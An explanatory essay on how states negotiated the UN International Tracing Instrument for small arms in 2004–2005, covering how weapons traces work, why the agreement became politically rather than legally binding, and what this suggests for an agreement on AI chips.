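# The negotiation of the International Tracing Instrument, its political form, and what it suggests for an agreement on AI chips

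## What is a weapons trace, and what does it mean for an agreement to be politically binding?

The International Tracing Instrument is a United Nations agreement under which states mark small arms and light weapons, keep records of them and help one another trace illicit ones. These are weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, from pistols and assault rifles to portable missile launchers. The UN General Assembly adopted the Instrument on 8 December 2005, after a working group open to all member states negotiated the text in 2004 and 2005. The Instrument is politically but not legally binding, and it doesn't cover ammunition. Most states that spoke in the negotiations wanted a treaty, and a large group of them wanted it to cover ammunition.

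### How a trace works

Most illicit small arms were legally made or imported and later diverted, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A trace is a search for the point of diversion. Investigators work out where a weapon in their possession came from, then follow its recorded owners to the last legal one.

Investigators begin by examining the weapon. Small Arms Survey (2009), a Geneva research project, set out the procedure in a guide to tracing in war zones. The investigator notes the model, the maker's mark, the serial number and any import mark, which a country adds when the weapon enters its territory to show who imported it. A serial number alone does not reliably identify a weapon, because factories number each model's production run separately and keep separate records for each. Letters before, after or inside the number are part of it, and if a clerk leaves them out, the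 weapon cannot be found in the files.

This first step often goes wrong. Small Arms Survey reviewed about 28,000 entries from weapons collections in Kosovo, Liberia and the Republic of the Congo and judged 75 per cent of them too imprecise for a trace. In Liberia, registrars had entered 6,839 weapons only as "AK-47" with a number, but many people use "AK-47" for any rifle of the Kalashnikov family.

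The investigating state must also establish that the weapon is illicit, for instance because its own law forbids possession or because the weapon arrived in breach of a UN embargo. It then sends a request to the most recent known importer if the weapon has an import mark, or to the country of manufacture if it doesn't. Police usually go through INTERPOL, the international police organisation. The national bureau in one country passes the request to the bureau in the other, which forwards it to whoever holds the records. UN sanctions panels, the investigators who monitor arms embargoes, have tended to write to governments and companies case by case. States answered only around 30 per cent of the panels' tracing requests in 2006 and 2007.

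If an investigator's request gets a reply, it comes as documents such as a factory's sales records, an export licence, a packing list or an army inventory. Each document may name the next recipient, and the investigator then turns to that recipient. The trace is complete when the records show where the weapon left legal possession.

In 2003, a UN panel successfully traced rifles found in Liberia. It had noticed unusually many Serbian M70 rifles among the warring factions and sent some serial numbers to Belgrade. The Serbian authorities confirmed that the Zastava factory had made the rifles in 2001 and 2002, and matched them to a shipment for Nigeria that a Belgrade company, Temex, had brokered. The panel already knew from earlier enquiries that the Nigerian end-user certificate, the document naming the final recipient, was forged and that the arms had gone straight to the forces of the Liberian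 president, Charles Taylor. Without those enquiries, the trace would have led to Nigeria, even though the records in Belgrade were complete. Serbia revoked Temex's arms-trading licences. Small Arms Survey treats the case as a textbook example and a rare success.

### One rifle and four states

In a hypothetical case, a factory in state A makes a rifle, which A exports to state B. Some years later, B re-exports it to state C. A thief steals it from an army depot in C, and police in state D seize it.

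If the rifle carries only the maker's mark and a serial number, D first writes to A, whose records show that the rifle went to B. D then writes to B, whose records show that it went to C. Finally, D writes to C, whose army inventory shows the depot. All three requests must succeed. If C had stamped the rifle on arrival, D could have started with C and needed only one request.

| Import marks on the rifle | Requests D sends | Result if B has lost its export record |
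|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (to A, B and C) | Trace ends at B |
| B's only | 2 (to B and C) | Trace ends at B |
| C's, with or without B's | 1 (to C) | Trace reaches the depot |

If the trace ends at B, D knows only that the rifle reached B. B's army may have lost it, a dealer there may have sold it illegally, or B may have exported it legally. C receives no request, and weapons continue to leak from the depot. A refusal to answer has the same effect as a lost file. Even with an import mark on the rifle, the trace ends at C if C kept no inventory.

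Gaps of this kind become likely as time passes. Suppose A exports the rifle in 2006, B re-exports it in 2014, D seizes it in 2020, and every state destroys its records after ten years. A's file disappears in 2016, so without an import mark the trace fails at the first request, even though B and C still hold everything D needs. *The Scope and Implications of a Tracing Mechanism* (2003), a technical study by Small Arms Survey and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, rejected a ten-year minimum as plainly unsatisfactory for weapons that last several decades. Import marks are also useful because importers tend to keep their files longer than manufacturers do, for tax and customs reasons. However, the cost of import marking had made it one of the hardest points to negotiate in 2005, and very few states were doing it in 2009.

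### Duties that attach to each item

The trace works only if D can tell the seized rifle from every other rifle of the same model. A rule that each weapon must have its own number and its own record is a unit-level obligation, meaning a duty that applies to each individual item. An export licence, by contrast, may cover a whole shipment with one document. A consignment of 10,000 rifles needs 10,000 marks and 10,000 register entries, plus another 10,000 marks if the importing country also stamps weapons.

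The cheaper alternative is lot marking, in which a whole production batch shares one code. Ammunition makers generally stamp a code on the base of each cartridge, and it usually identifies the batch rather than the individual round. If the whole batch went to one buyer, an investigator can find that buyer as easily as with a serial number. If the factory split the batch among five buyers, the investigator can't tell from the code alone which of them received the cartridge.

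Manufacturers commonly put serial numbers on products such as computers, car parts and toys, as UNIDIR and Small Arms Survey point out. The obligation makes a government responsible for ensuring that each weapon has a number and that somebody records each change of hands. Tracing a weapon across borders also requires the government to be willing to share the record with a foreign state.

People who design controls on AI chips, the processors built to train or run large AI models, look at this case because some of their proposals would also give each chip its own identity and a record of who holds it and where. No such international agreement exists for chips. The tracing talks presented every UN member state with duties that would apply to each individual weapon, and weapons are goods that governments themselves buy, export and guard for their security.

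### Legal and political commitments

A legally binding agreement creates duties under international law, normally for the states that have formally consented to be bound by ratifying or acceding to it. Under a politically binding agreement, a state commits itself publicly but takes on no such duties.

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now trying to clarify the line between legally and politically binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the current draft as chair of the Commission's drafting committee. The draft states that a political agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. A sentence in the text disclaiming legal force is normally sufficient evidence of that intention, though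 other clauses may contradict it, and a title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the question. The draft includes the words "as such" because a political agreement can still have force in a country's domestic law or affect how lawyers interpret a treaty. Forteau (2024), in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, likewise warned against assuming that these agreements have no legal effect.

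Comparing the Instrument with a treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), or Firearms Protocol, shows the practical differences. The General Assembly adopted both texts. For the Protocol, adoption on 31 May 2001 only fixed the wording. Governments then had to sign and ratify it, often with a vote in parliament, and it could not enter into force until 40 of them had done so. It entered into force on 3 July 2005. The Instrument needed no second step and took effect on adoption, less than six months after the negotiators had finished. But Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots*, a history and analysis of the negotiation, records that a few weeks before it took effect, many states had still not worked out how to bring their laws into line.

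The Instrument also covers more states than the Protocol. It applies politically to every UN member, including all the producers of small arms. The Protocol binds only the states that join it, and the United States, for one, has not.

A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong under international law, and the other parties may demand that it stop and repair the harm. The Firearms Protocol also obliges its parties to try to settle disputes by negotiation. If a state ignores a political commitment, other governments have no legal claim based on it, but they can criticise the state, raise the matter at review meetings and trust the state less next time. The practical importance of this difference depends on whether anyone presses the legal claim. The Protocol's early record is discouraging. Small Arms Survey found in 2009 that few of the 74 signatories it counted did the marking that the treaty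 required of them.

### How one state can block a text

UN negotiations on small arms had worked by consensus, which means that a meeting adopts a text without a vote when no state formally objects. A single state can therefore block a proposal that a hundred others support by continuing to object, even though the same proposal would pass easily under a two-thirds rule.

A state that blocks consensus loses whatever it liked in the text and has to object openly. The other states can soften the disputed clause, leave the question open, or conclude a treaty elsewhere without the objector. On the last day of the tracing talks, most states still supported a legally binding text, but one state said it could not accept that. Nobody called a vote, and late that evening the working group agreed by consensus on a politically binding text. Small Arms Survey cautions that without a vote, nobody can measure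 the extent of the opposition. A government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet while another objects.

### The two texts of 2001

The negotiators could build on two agreements that UN member states had adopted in the summer of 2001, the Firearms Protocol and the Programme of Action. According to UNIDIR's *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (2026), states adopted them to strengthen control over weapons through their whole life cycle and to counter diversion and trafficking.

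The Firearms Protocol, which supplements the UN convention against transnational organised crime, is primarily a crime-fighting treaty. Parties must criminalise illicit manufacture and trafficking, as well as the removal or falsification of marks. They must require a unique mark on each firearm at manufacture and a further mark at import, showing the country and, where possible, the year of import. They must also ensure that records are kept for at least ten years and answer tracing requests promptly, "within available means". The treaty also covers parts and ammunition, but less strictly, requiring records of them only "where appropriate and feasible". Its definition of a firearm requires a barrel, which excludes portable anti-aircraft missiles launched from a tube.

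The Protocol also excludes state-to-state transactions, and state transfers where applying it would prejudice a party's right to act in the interest of national security. In the invented case, if A's government had sold the rifle directly to B's government, either could tell D that the treaty did not cover the sale, and the trace would stop even though all the records were intact. UNIDIR and Small Arms Survey foresaw this problem for arms reaching war zones and embargoed countries, since these arms often start out in military stocks. They concluded that tracing arrangements built on the broader Programme of Action were needed as well.

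The Programme of Action, which states agreed in July 2001, is a politically binding plan against the illicit small arms trade "in all its aspects", including in war zones. Participating states undertook to ensure that licensed manufacturers put a unique mark on each weapon, to keep records "for as long as possible", and to strengthen their ability to cooperate in tracing. The text does not define small arms and light weapons, so governments could agree to it while disagreeing about what it covered. For example, a UN expert panel had included ammunition since 1997, but many governments were reluctant to include it. A proposal to recommend talks on a legally binding tracing instrument had considerable support at the conference that produced the Programme. In the final text, however, states only asked the UN to study whether a tracing instrument was feasible, and did not indicate that it should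 be legally binding.

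## How was the instrument negotiated, and why did the talks nearly fail?

By 2001, only the feasibility study remained of a more ambitious plan. In 1997, a UN panel of government experts had recommended a study of weapons marking, and the Organization of American States had adopted regional rules on marking, records and tracing. Outside government, only a small group of specialists followed the subject at first, but the group had grown by 2000. International Alert (2000), a peacebuilding charity, wanted internationally agreed minimum standards for marking and record-keeping. GRIP, a Brussels research institute that received Belgian government funding for some of its work, published a long study arguing for new international measures. Gun owners were also involved through the World Forum on the Future of Sport Shooting Activities (WFSA), which held a workshop in Sardinia and drew up model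 standards for marking firearms.

France and Switzerland began a diplomatic initiative on marking and tracing small arms in early 2000. Under their plan, factories would mark every weapon they made and governments would keep records. Swissinfo's *Switzerland and France call for new controls on small arms* reported that governments would also have to mark or destroy any weapon without proper marks. The European Union went further in December 2000 and called for an international convention on tracing.

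### From the 2001 conference to an open mandate

Hardly anyone at the 2001 conference objected to marking itself. According to Small Arms Survey (2002), the first dispute was over a single worldwide marking system, which states dropped early. The second was over a commitment to negotiate a treaty, which the Arab group, China and the United States opposed. China had held this view since the Firearms Protocol talks began in the 1990s. The United States wanted work on illicit small arms to stay regional or, if it had to be global, to treat the trade as a matter of crime. It also objected to any mention of legally binding UN disarmament action. Small Arms Survey gives no separate reason for the Arab group's position on tracing, but elsewhere in the talks the group fought to protect legal arms transfers from restriction. The United Nations reported that a French minister told the conference France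 and Switzerland would carry on even if there was "no convention right away".

The conference ended with overnight bargaining over two other paragraphs, one on civilian ownership of weapons and one on supplying arms to non-state groups. Only the United States insisted on deleting them. African states held out until about six in the morning, then gave way so that the Programme of Action could pass. Small Arms Survey adds that many delegations had been content to stay silent and hide behind the American position.

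The expert group that carried out the feasibility study met three times between July 2002 and June 2003. It had members from 23 states, according to the United Nations' *Third Session of Group of Governmental Experts on Tracing Illicit Small Arms* (2003), and the Indian ambassador Rakesh Sood chaired it. The experts agreed unanimously that a tracing instrument was desirable and feasible, and that states should negotiate one at the UN. But some would not recommend a legally binding text, so the group wrote only that the instrument's character "will be determined in the course of negotiations". The group also called ammunition part of the small arms problem but gave no guidance on how to mark or record it.

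The General Assembly settled neither question when it wrote the mandate for the talks. The first United Nations draft of the resolution repeated the experts' sentence on the instrument's character. In the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, Italy spoke for the European Union and asked for the ambiguity to be addressed, adding that a legally binding instrument would be highly beneficial. The committee kept the wording and approved the draft by 162 votes to 1. The United States cast the only vote against, objecting to nearly $1.9 million in unbudgeted costs, but said that it strongly supported the substance. According to the United Nations press release, South Africa, one of the sponsors, found it very distressing that the committee had to abandon consensus.

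The outcome was resolution 58/241, the UN General Assembly's *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2004). It created the working group and gave it three two-week sessions. The future instrument was to take account of states' national security and legal interests. The resolution does not mention ammunition. The dispute over money was no longer an obstacle by the time the resolution reached the full Assembly on 23 December 2003, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

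### The chairman's drafts

The working group first met in New York on 3 February 2004 to organise its work. It elected Ambassador Anton Thalmann of Switzerland as chairman and adopted the rules of procedure of the 2001 conference.

The first full session opened on 14 June 2004 without a draft to negotiate. Thalmann, the chairman, had circulated a discussion paper based largely on the expert group's report. By the third day, a debate on the instrument's character had made it clear that states were divided. Thalmann then handed out questionnaires on marking, record-keeping and cooperation in tracing, and used the answers to write a first draft. Before finishing it, he visited INTERPOL in Lyon to ask how it could help, and consulted governments in New York on the hardest points. Member states received the draft in December.

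UN negotiators often work from a "rolling text", into which delegations insert their own wording. Disputed words stay in square brackets until someone gives them up. Every state can see its proposals on the page, but the text may fill with brackets that take weeks to remove. In Thalmann's group, delegations instead commented on his draft, and he wrote the next one himself. Some were unhappy with this method, but the group accepted it at the start of the second session, in January 2005, because it had so little time. Thalmann produced a second draft during that session and a third in mid-April.

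Thalmann left open in all three drafts whether the instrument would be a treaty, and tried to word them to suit either outcome. As chairman, he could choose between two versions of a record-keeping rule, but only the governments could decide whether they were making a treaty.

At the third session, from 6 to 17 June 2005, the group read the third draft paragraph by paragraph. If nobody objected to a paragraph, the group adopted it provisionally, subject to approval by governments. UN staff circulated a daily list of settled paragraphs. About halfway through, Thalmann asked four delegations to act as facilitators and look for a compromise on one of the most divisive questions. He later gave other delegations responsibility for individual paragraphs.

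| Question | Facilitator | Situation on Thursday 16 June | When states agreed on Friday 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of small arms and light weapons | Brazil | Agreement within reach | Afternoon |
| Import marking | Belgium | Far apart | Evening |
| Ammunition | South Africa | Far apart | Evening |
| Instrument character | India | Far apart | Late evening |

By that Thursday, states were also arguing about the role of UN peacekeeping operations in tracing.

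The group saved some time by leaving things out. The preamble has nine paragraphs, compared with 22 in the Programme of Action. Some delegations had warned that each principle one side inserted would lead another to demand a rival one, for example a mention of self-determination to balance a mention of terrorism. States could not agree to mention terrorism, so the word does not appear. They also gave up on technical annexes, which would have included voluntary best practice and standard forms for tracing requests. According to the Small Arms Survey, some states insisted that the group would have to agree on the content of even voluntary annexes.

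### NGOs and gun owners

NGOs and gun owners' groups saw very little of this work. They had been visible in 2001, when 119 organisations registered for the conference and both camps addressed a plenary session. The National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, worked closely with the US delegation, which included some of its members. Small Arms Survey judged that gun owners' groups had more influence than their opponents on the weakening of the 2001 text, because they influenced one state, the United States. The expert group also heard from both camps, with presentations from GRIP, the Quaker UN Office and the WFSA.

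The working group closed its meetings to NGOs on 17 June 2004, after four days. The International Action Network on Small Arms, a coalition of groups that favour stricter controls, had asked that it and the WFSA be allowed to stay as observers, but the working group refused. The 2001 rules, reissued as the United Nations' *Rules of procedure of the Conference* (2016), permitted the refusal because they let organisations attend only open meetings.

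After that, both camps lobbied delegates outside the room, handed out position papers and held lunchtime briefings. A few of their experts sat on national delegations. Small Arms Survey concluded that the result seemed quite independent of civil society. Many governments took positions close to those of the control campaigners, but the campaigners got neither a treaty nor the inclusion of ammunition. The gun owners' influence is harder to measure. Small Arms Survey saw signs of it in some states' positions, and a lobby that has already persuaded a government at home has less need to attend the talks.

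### Forty per cent with three days left

Peter Batchelor and Glenn McDonald report in UNIDIR's *Taking Action on Small Arms* (2006) that, with three days left, the working group had agreed only around 40 per cent of the Instrument's operative provisions, which contain its commitments. By Thursday evening, with one day left, it had agreed just over 60 per cent. If each of the final text's 38 numbered paragraphs counts as one provision, the group had settled about 15 and then about 23. It therefore had almost as much left to settle on the last day as it had settled in the first seven working days.

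Thalmann waited until that Thursday evening to issue his package proposal, a single set of compromises on every open question except the instrument's character. With a package, a delegation can accept a paragraph it dislikes in return for one it wants, and can show its government what it gained. Issuing a package late has advantages because negotiators seldom make their last concessions while they still have time to hold out for more. But Batchelor and McDonald considered the tactic riskier than usual here because so many issues were still open and many were technically complex.

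On Friday afternoon, it still seemed that the group might run out of time. Delegations accepted most of the package shortly before the chairman suspended the meeting. That evening he led informal talks that settled import marking, ammunition and peacekeeping. He also offered three options for the instrument's character, and the group accepted a politically binding text. The delegates then adopted their report.

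### Why agreement came so late

Batchelor and McDonald both advised Thalmann during the talks, and McDonald also wrote Small Arms Survey's account, so the two most detailed histories are not independent of each other. Both advisers saw the bargaining firsthand, but they also had some reason to fault the mandate and the delegations before Thalmann's methods. For example, Thalmann might have left more time by proposing a package earlier, although delegations might have refused to trade so soon.

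Batchelor and McDonald give most weight to the decision to leave open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political text. This made drafting harder, because a treaty needs clauses on entry into force and amendment and a political text does not. It also made some delegations cautious. During the final session, the chairman learned that several were trying to weaken his third draft because they assumed the text would be legally binding. Batchelor and McDonald suggest that the rules might have been stronger if everyone had known earlier that the text would be political. That is plausible for those delegations, but the many states that wanted a treaty might have put less effort into the talks if they had known from the start that they would not get one.

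It is also hard to see who could have decided the question sooner. The expert group had failed to agree on it, and the European Union's request for clarity had changed nothing. The opponents of 2001 would have had good reason to resist a mandate that specified a treaty, and the much larger group of treaty supporters might have resisted one that specified a political text. Negotiations probably could not have started without the open wording.

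Ammunition caused similar trouble because several states said it lay outside the mandate and refused to discuss it. This left no compromise to negotiate until the last hours. The group spent a good deal of time on the subject and ended with little more than a recommendation that the UN deal with ammunition separately.

The group had six weeks and spent the first two without a draft, which left only four to negotiate the wording. In that time, delegates had to resolve disputes over the roles of the UN and INTERPOL as well as the larger questions. They could hardly have finished without the standards in the expert group's report and the ready-made language of the Firearms Protocol.

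Many delegations, from both large and small states, also had a poor grasp of the technical issues. Some that seemed to want an effective instrument argued for changes that would have weakened it, which Batchelor and McDonald call the diplomatic equivalent of "friendly fire". They give no example, but a diplomat who believed that the maker's serial number was enough to trace a rifle might regard an import mark as a needless expense, even though the mark may reduce three tracing requests to one. Delegations had plenty of information available, including the expert report, studies by NGOs and a briefing from INTERPOL's representative, but it did not reach everyone who needed it. Excluding the NGOs probably made this worse, since they employed many of the specialists. Batchelor and McDonald think that the misunderstandings did minimal harm in this case, but they are more worried about later talks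 on equally technical subjects.

They count political will, their last factor, among the causes of both the near-failure and the success. It explains little, because they infer that states wanted an agreement largely from the fact that states eventually reached one.

### Why nobody forced a vote

Frustration grew in the final session as a few states refused to compromise on points they had declared non-negotiable. According to Batchelor and McDonald, it even seemed possible that the group would break with the tradition of consensus and vote.

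The rules allowed a vote, but only after delegates had exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. If someone still wanted a vote on a matter of substance, the chairman had to postpone it for 48 hours and use the time to seek agreement. The working group's last session ended on Friday 17 June, so the rules, read literally, required a delegation to ask for a vote by Wednesday, when much of the text was still unsettled. Suspending a rule required 24 hours' notice unless nobody objected. By the time the group reached its final deadlock on Friday evening, it was too late for a vote on substance without more meeting time or the consent of the states that stood to lose.

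The majority required is less clear. The United Nations rules set a two-thirds majority for the conference's decisions on substance but a simple majority for its committees and working groups. Neither history explains which threshold applied to a separate working group that had borrowed the conference's rules. Declared supporters of a treaty far outnumbered its opponents, so they might well have won a vote under either threshold.

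Even if treaty supporters had won a vote, the states that voted against the treaty could have stayed out of it, which would have made the victory less valuable. A vote would also have ended the consensus approach, and states had been unhappy to lose consensus in 2003 even over a budget. Small Arms Survey reports that treaty supporters gave way partly to keep what they had gained in the text and partly to preserve consensus.

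The timing of the talks made failure more damaging. In May 2005, one month before the last session, the conference reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without substantive agreement. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the UN Disarmament Commission in New York were almost deadlocked. Small arms were one of the few areas of UN arms control still making progress, and a collapse would have endangered the next item on the agenda, controls on the brokers who arrange arms deals. Batchelor and McDonald list this timing first among the reasons the talks succeeded.

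The pressure to avoid another failure was probably greatest on the governments that cared most about keeping the UN process alive, many of which were asking for a treaty. Governments willing to accept having no tracing instrument had less reason to give way. African states had faced much the same choice on the last night of the 2001 conference and had yielded to save the Programme of Action. In June 2005 every state compromised on something, but a small minority held to its non-negotiable demands until the end.

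## Why did states settle for a political rather than a legal instrument?

The United States demanded at the first full session in June 2004 that the Instrument not be a treaty and, according to Small Arms Survey, repeated this demand for the rest of the talks. Egypt, Israel and Japan also indicated that they preferred a politically binding text, but hesitantly and in ambiguous terms. The European Union, ten associated states, and the Latin American, Caribbean and sub-Saharan African countries wanted a treaty. China had opposed a commitment to treaty talks in 2001, but Small Arms Survey does not list it among the opponents of a treaty in 2004 and 2005. China may have softened its view or been content to let the United States object.

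India took no side on 16 June 2004, the day of the first debate on the question. *Statement by Mr. Jayant Prasad, Ambassador & Permanent Representative of India* (Prasad, 2004) proposed letting the form emerge as delegations worked out the provisions. It pointed to the talks on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs that armies leave behind, which had finished the year before. Those talks produced a binding protocol, but they were held under an existing treaty on conventional weapons, whose parties had added protocols before. The tracing talks were held under a programme that was itself only politically binding.

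The American reasons are less clear, because Small Arms Survey lists the arguments for a political text without saying which government made which. According to AP's *Key Manufacturers to Adopt Industry Regulations on Marking and Tracing Small Arms*, John Bolton, then a US under-secretary of state, said at the 2001 conference that Washington did not want to commit itself before it knew all the details of an agreement. He did not exclude a "treaty-like commitment" later. The United States already had its own marking and tracing system, so it was not objecting to the practice. After the deal, the US government called for "aggressive steps" to carry out the tracing agreement, but in the same statement it rejected formal negotiations or a formal agreement on arms transfers. A treaty would also have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. By 2005, the Senate had still not approved a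 firearms convention of the Organization of American States that President Clinton had sent it in 1998.

The treaty camp was large but not fully united. In January 2005, a few days before the second session, American diplomats raised the talks with the French foreign ministry. According to a cable that later leaked, US Embassy Paris' *French Response to Demarche on Marking and Tracing of SA/LW* (2005), a French official told them that France was "not a strong proponent" of a legally binding document but would support European initiatives to keep the EU together. US Embassy Paris' *SA/LW Negotiations on Marking and Tracing* (2005), a second cable from around the start of the final session, reports that France would accept a political text rather than have no agreement. These are American summaries of French remarks, and the French officials may have been telling the Americans what they wanted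 to hear. Even so, Washington now had reason to think that France, which had launched the initiative with Switzerland in 2000, would settle for less than a treaty.

### The case for a political text

Small Arms Survey lists ten arguments on each side and concludes that they had little if any influence on delegations that already held a position. Some of the arguments are still much better than others.

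Supporters of a political text said that six weeks was too short to negotiate a treaty. The record partly supports them, since delegations barely finished a text that had no clauses on entry into force. But such clauses are fairly standard, the Firearms Protocol offered a model, and the General Assembly could have granted more time, as it had for a binding protocol on the safety of UN personnel, which took four years to negotiate. The UN General Assembly's *61st plenary meeting* (2005) shows that the Assembly adopted that protocol without a vote on the same day as the Instrument. States that disliked the protocol's coverage of relief work had obtained a right to opt out for operations that respond only to a natural disaster. Negotiators can therefore sometimes keep reluctant governments inside a treaty by giving them exceptions, if they have the time to work them out.

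A treaty would also have taken effect later. The Firearms Protocol, for example, took four years to enter into force. Negotiators could have shortened the delay by requiring fewer ratifications than the Protocol's 40, but the tracing treaty would then have entered into force for fewer states.

A political text, adopted by consensus, would apply to every UN member, including all the producers. Universal coverage matters more in tracing than in many other fields, because one missing state can make the others' records useless. In the earlier example of the seized rifle, if state B stays outside a tracing treaty, it has no legal duty to answer D, and without that answer D doesn't learn that it should ask C. But a government that refuses to accept a legal duty to answer requests may also ignore a political one. The United States was probably more likely than most such governments to cooperate,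 because it had objected to the form and not to tracing.

Some states said that they would find it hard to ratify a treaty, and the American experience with the regional convention shows that this was a real obstacle. But it was a reason only for those states to stay out. The others could have ratified a treaty among themselves, as they did with the Firearms Protocol, though they would have lost the absent states' cooperation. The difficulty of ratification was therefore a reason to choose a political instrument only if wide participation mattered.

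Supporters also said that a political text could be as effective as a treaty if its commitments were precise and states had a strong will to carry them out. A treaty would presumably work as well under those conditions, however. Supporters cited the Programme of Action as proof that states could cooperate effectively without a legal instrument, but Patrick Mc Carthy's review of its first five years, in UNIDIR's collection, gives little support for that claim. He found that 136 states had reported at least once on what they had done under the Programme, but only five had done so every year, although the Programme set no reporting schedule. He concluded that political support remained strong but had not led to strong implementation. The Firearms Protocol's early record was also poor, so neither side could show from experience that its preferred form worked.

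The last serious argument was that a treaty is hard to revise. Amendments normally need ratification, and states that don't ratify them remain bound by the old version. Sarah Parker, also writing in UNIDIR's collection, found that governments had repeatedly used follow-up conferences to strengthen political agreements, for example on the status of women. They had moved from statements of goodwill towards specific obligations, and could do so without following the law of treaties. The Instrument provides for reviews of its "future development", which could include turning it into a treaty. But small arms meetings worked by consensus, so a state that had blocked a treaty in 2005 could also block a later change of form.

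### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argued that the text had to be legally binding for states to comply with it and for anyone to enforce it. A treaty gives an injured state a legal claim, but it does not by itself create an inspector to check factory records or a court that must hear the case. Negotiators can also add reporting and review to a political text, and the Instrument commits states to regular reports and meetings on how they are carrying it out. A treaty without these might have had less effect.

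Treaty supporters said that governments needed a legal instrument to change their national laws and practices, while opponents said that governments could change them without one. Both can be right about different countries. A parliament can pass a law on marking without a treaty, but a minister who wants that law may find it easier to get parliamentary time and money if a treaty requires it. In some countries, a ratified treaty also becomes part of domestic law. For a government that needs neither form of help, a legal instrument adds little.

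Both sides appealed to precedent too. Opponents of a treaty argued that an instrument negotiated under the Programme of Action should be political because the Programme was. This does not follow, because states can start with a political plan and then agree on a treaty to carry out part of it. Treaty supporters feared that a political text would set a bad example for the next steps on small arms and for other UN arms control talks. Their fear was reasonable in 2005, but they overestimated the force of precedent. In 2013, after negotiators had failed to reach consensus, the General Assembly voted to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms.

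Finally, treaty supporters said that only a legal instrument would show the world's determination to deal with small arms, and that a political one would signal weak commitment. A promise is indeed stronger evidence of commitment if breaking it would harm the state that made it. But the states most ready to ratify are usually those whose commitment is least in doubt, so a treaty that the reluctant states stayed out of would have shown little except the determination of the others.

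### Treaty-level caution in a political text

Supporters of a political text also argued that governments would promise less in a treaty. Unlike most arguments on either side, this one has direct support in the negotiating record. Batchelor and McDonald describe attempts to weaken the third draft by delegations that expected a treaty and bargained over marking and record-keeping as if their governments might have to answer for each lapse under international law. Those delegations could not know that the instrument would be political until late on the final evening, after the group had settled every paragraph.

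These delegations therefore weakened the content to protect themselves in case the text became legally binding, which it never did. In theory, the group could have restored what they had cut, but it had no time, and reopening one paragraph would have put the whole package at risk.

It is hard to say how much the prospect of a treaty weakened the text. Batchelor and McDonald do not name the delegations or provisions involved, and a government may cite legal caution when it dislikes a rule for some other reason. For example, earlier language modelled on the Firearms Protocol had made import marking mandatory, but on the last evening the group reduced it to a strong recommendation. Some governments may have feared a legal duty, but Small Arms Survey reports that many were worried about the cost, which would be the same whether or not the agreement was binding. Nor did the prospect of a treaty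 make governments cautious about everything, since the Instrument goes well beyond the Protocol's single open-ended provision on cooperation in tracing.

The finding is also a problem for those who wanted a treaty, because a tracing treaty agreed in June 2005 would probably have contained no more than the Instrument does, and might have contained less. If they had got one, the cautious delegations would have had no reason to soften their positions, and others might have asked for further cuts to the text once they knew it would be legally binding.

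### Force, depth and participation

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson 1991) gives four main reasons why governments choose informal agreements: to avoid formal and visible pledges, to avoid ratification, to remain free to renegotiate, or to reach agreement quickly. The last three are almost the same as the arguments delegations made in the working group. But a state risks less of its reputation on an informal promise, so other states can rely on it less.

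Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treated legal force as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly an agreement obliges states, how precise its rules are, and how far it hands interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Hard law makes promises more credible but leaves governments less freedom. Softer law makes compromise easier between governments with different interests. By these measures, the Instrument is soft in its obligation but fairly precise. In the United Nations text, states "will" ensure that marks are on an exposed surface and recognisable without tools, where a treaty would normally use "shall". No outside body decides whether states have done so.

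Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argued that an agreement is either a contract, which is legally binding, or a pledge, which is not, and rejected the idea of a scale between them. An agreement's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway, is separate from its legal form, and so is its machinery for monitoring and enforcement. Governments can trade these features against each other. They may insist on shallow commitments or weak monitoring to limit their risk in a contract, and they may promise more in a pledge.

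*The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2005) explains why states might reject legal force even if it would make them comply more often. A state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation, but nobody receives an equivalent gain, whereas a company that breaks a contract pays damages to its partner. If even well-meaning states are likely to commit breaches, states may therefore be better off collectively with a promise that is not legally binding. Such breaches could happen in many ways under a tracing agreement. For example, a fire could destroy an army's inventory, or a clerk could miscopy a serial number.

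A text that binds more tightly or demands more will usually attract fewer states. Negotiators who don't need consensus can accept this and go ahead with the states that are willing. In the working group, the treaty supporters could do this only by forcing a vote or taking the project elsewhere. The text had to be acceptable to every state that was prepared to object, and most of the others got a weaker form than they wanted.

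A political instrument can encourage governments to promise more only if they know, while negotiating its content, that it won't be legally binding. In the 2005 tracing talks they didn't know, because the mandate left the form open, an approach India also advised. At least a few governments negotiated as if the text would be legally binding, and the result was as cautious as a treaty but without a treaty's legal force.

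The positions states took also fit the theory only in part. If Guzman is right, governments with poor archives should be wary of legal duties they may fail to meet. Yet sub-Saharan African and Caribbean states, many of which had little money for record-keeping, asked for a treaty. They probably expected to send more tracing requests than they received, and to benefit from duties that fell mainly on the countries that make and export weapons. Producers would then have the most reason to resist, as the United States did. But a state's place in the arms trade cannot be the whole explanation, because the EU also had large arms manufacturers among its members and supported a treaty, though France did so without much enthusiasm.

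### Three options on the last evening

The working group began its last day, Friday 17 June 2005, with another debate on whether the instrument should be legal or political, and positions had hardly changed. Only one state ruled out a treaty, but others stressed the need for consensus, which in practice meant a political text. A few states proposed for the first time that the group leave the question to the General Assembly.

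In the informal talks that evening, Thalmann, the chairman, offered three options: a legally binding instrument, a politically binding instrument, or no agreement on the point, which would leave it to the General Assembly. When the formal meeting resumed, the group quickly approved the outstanding paragraphs, and he asked delegations to choose. According to Batchelor and McDonald, several states objected to the first option. Some of them may have spoken only of consensus that morning, before they had to answer a direct question. Nobody objected to the second option, so the group adopted it by consensus without needing to consider the third.

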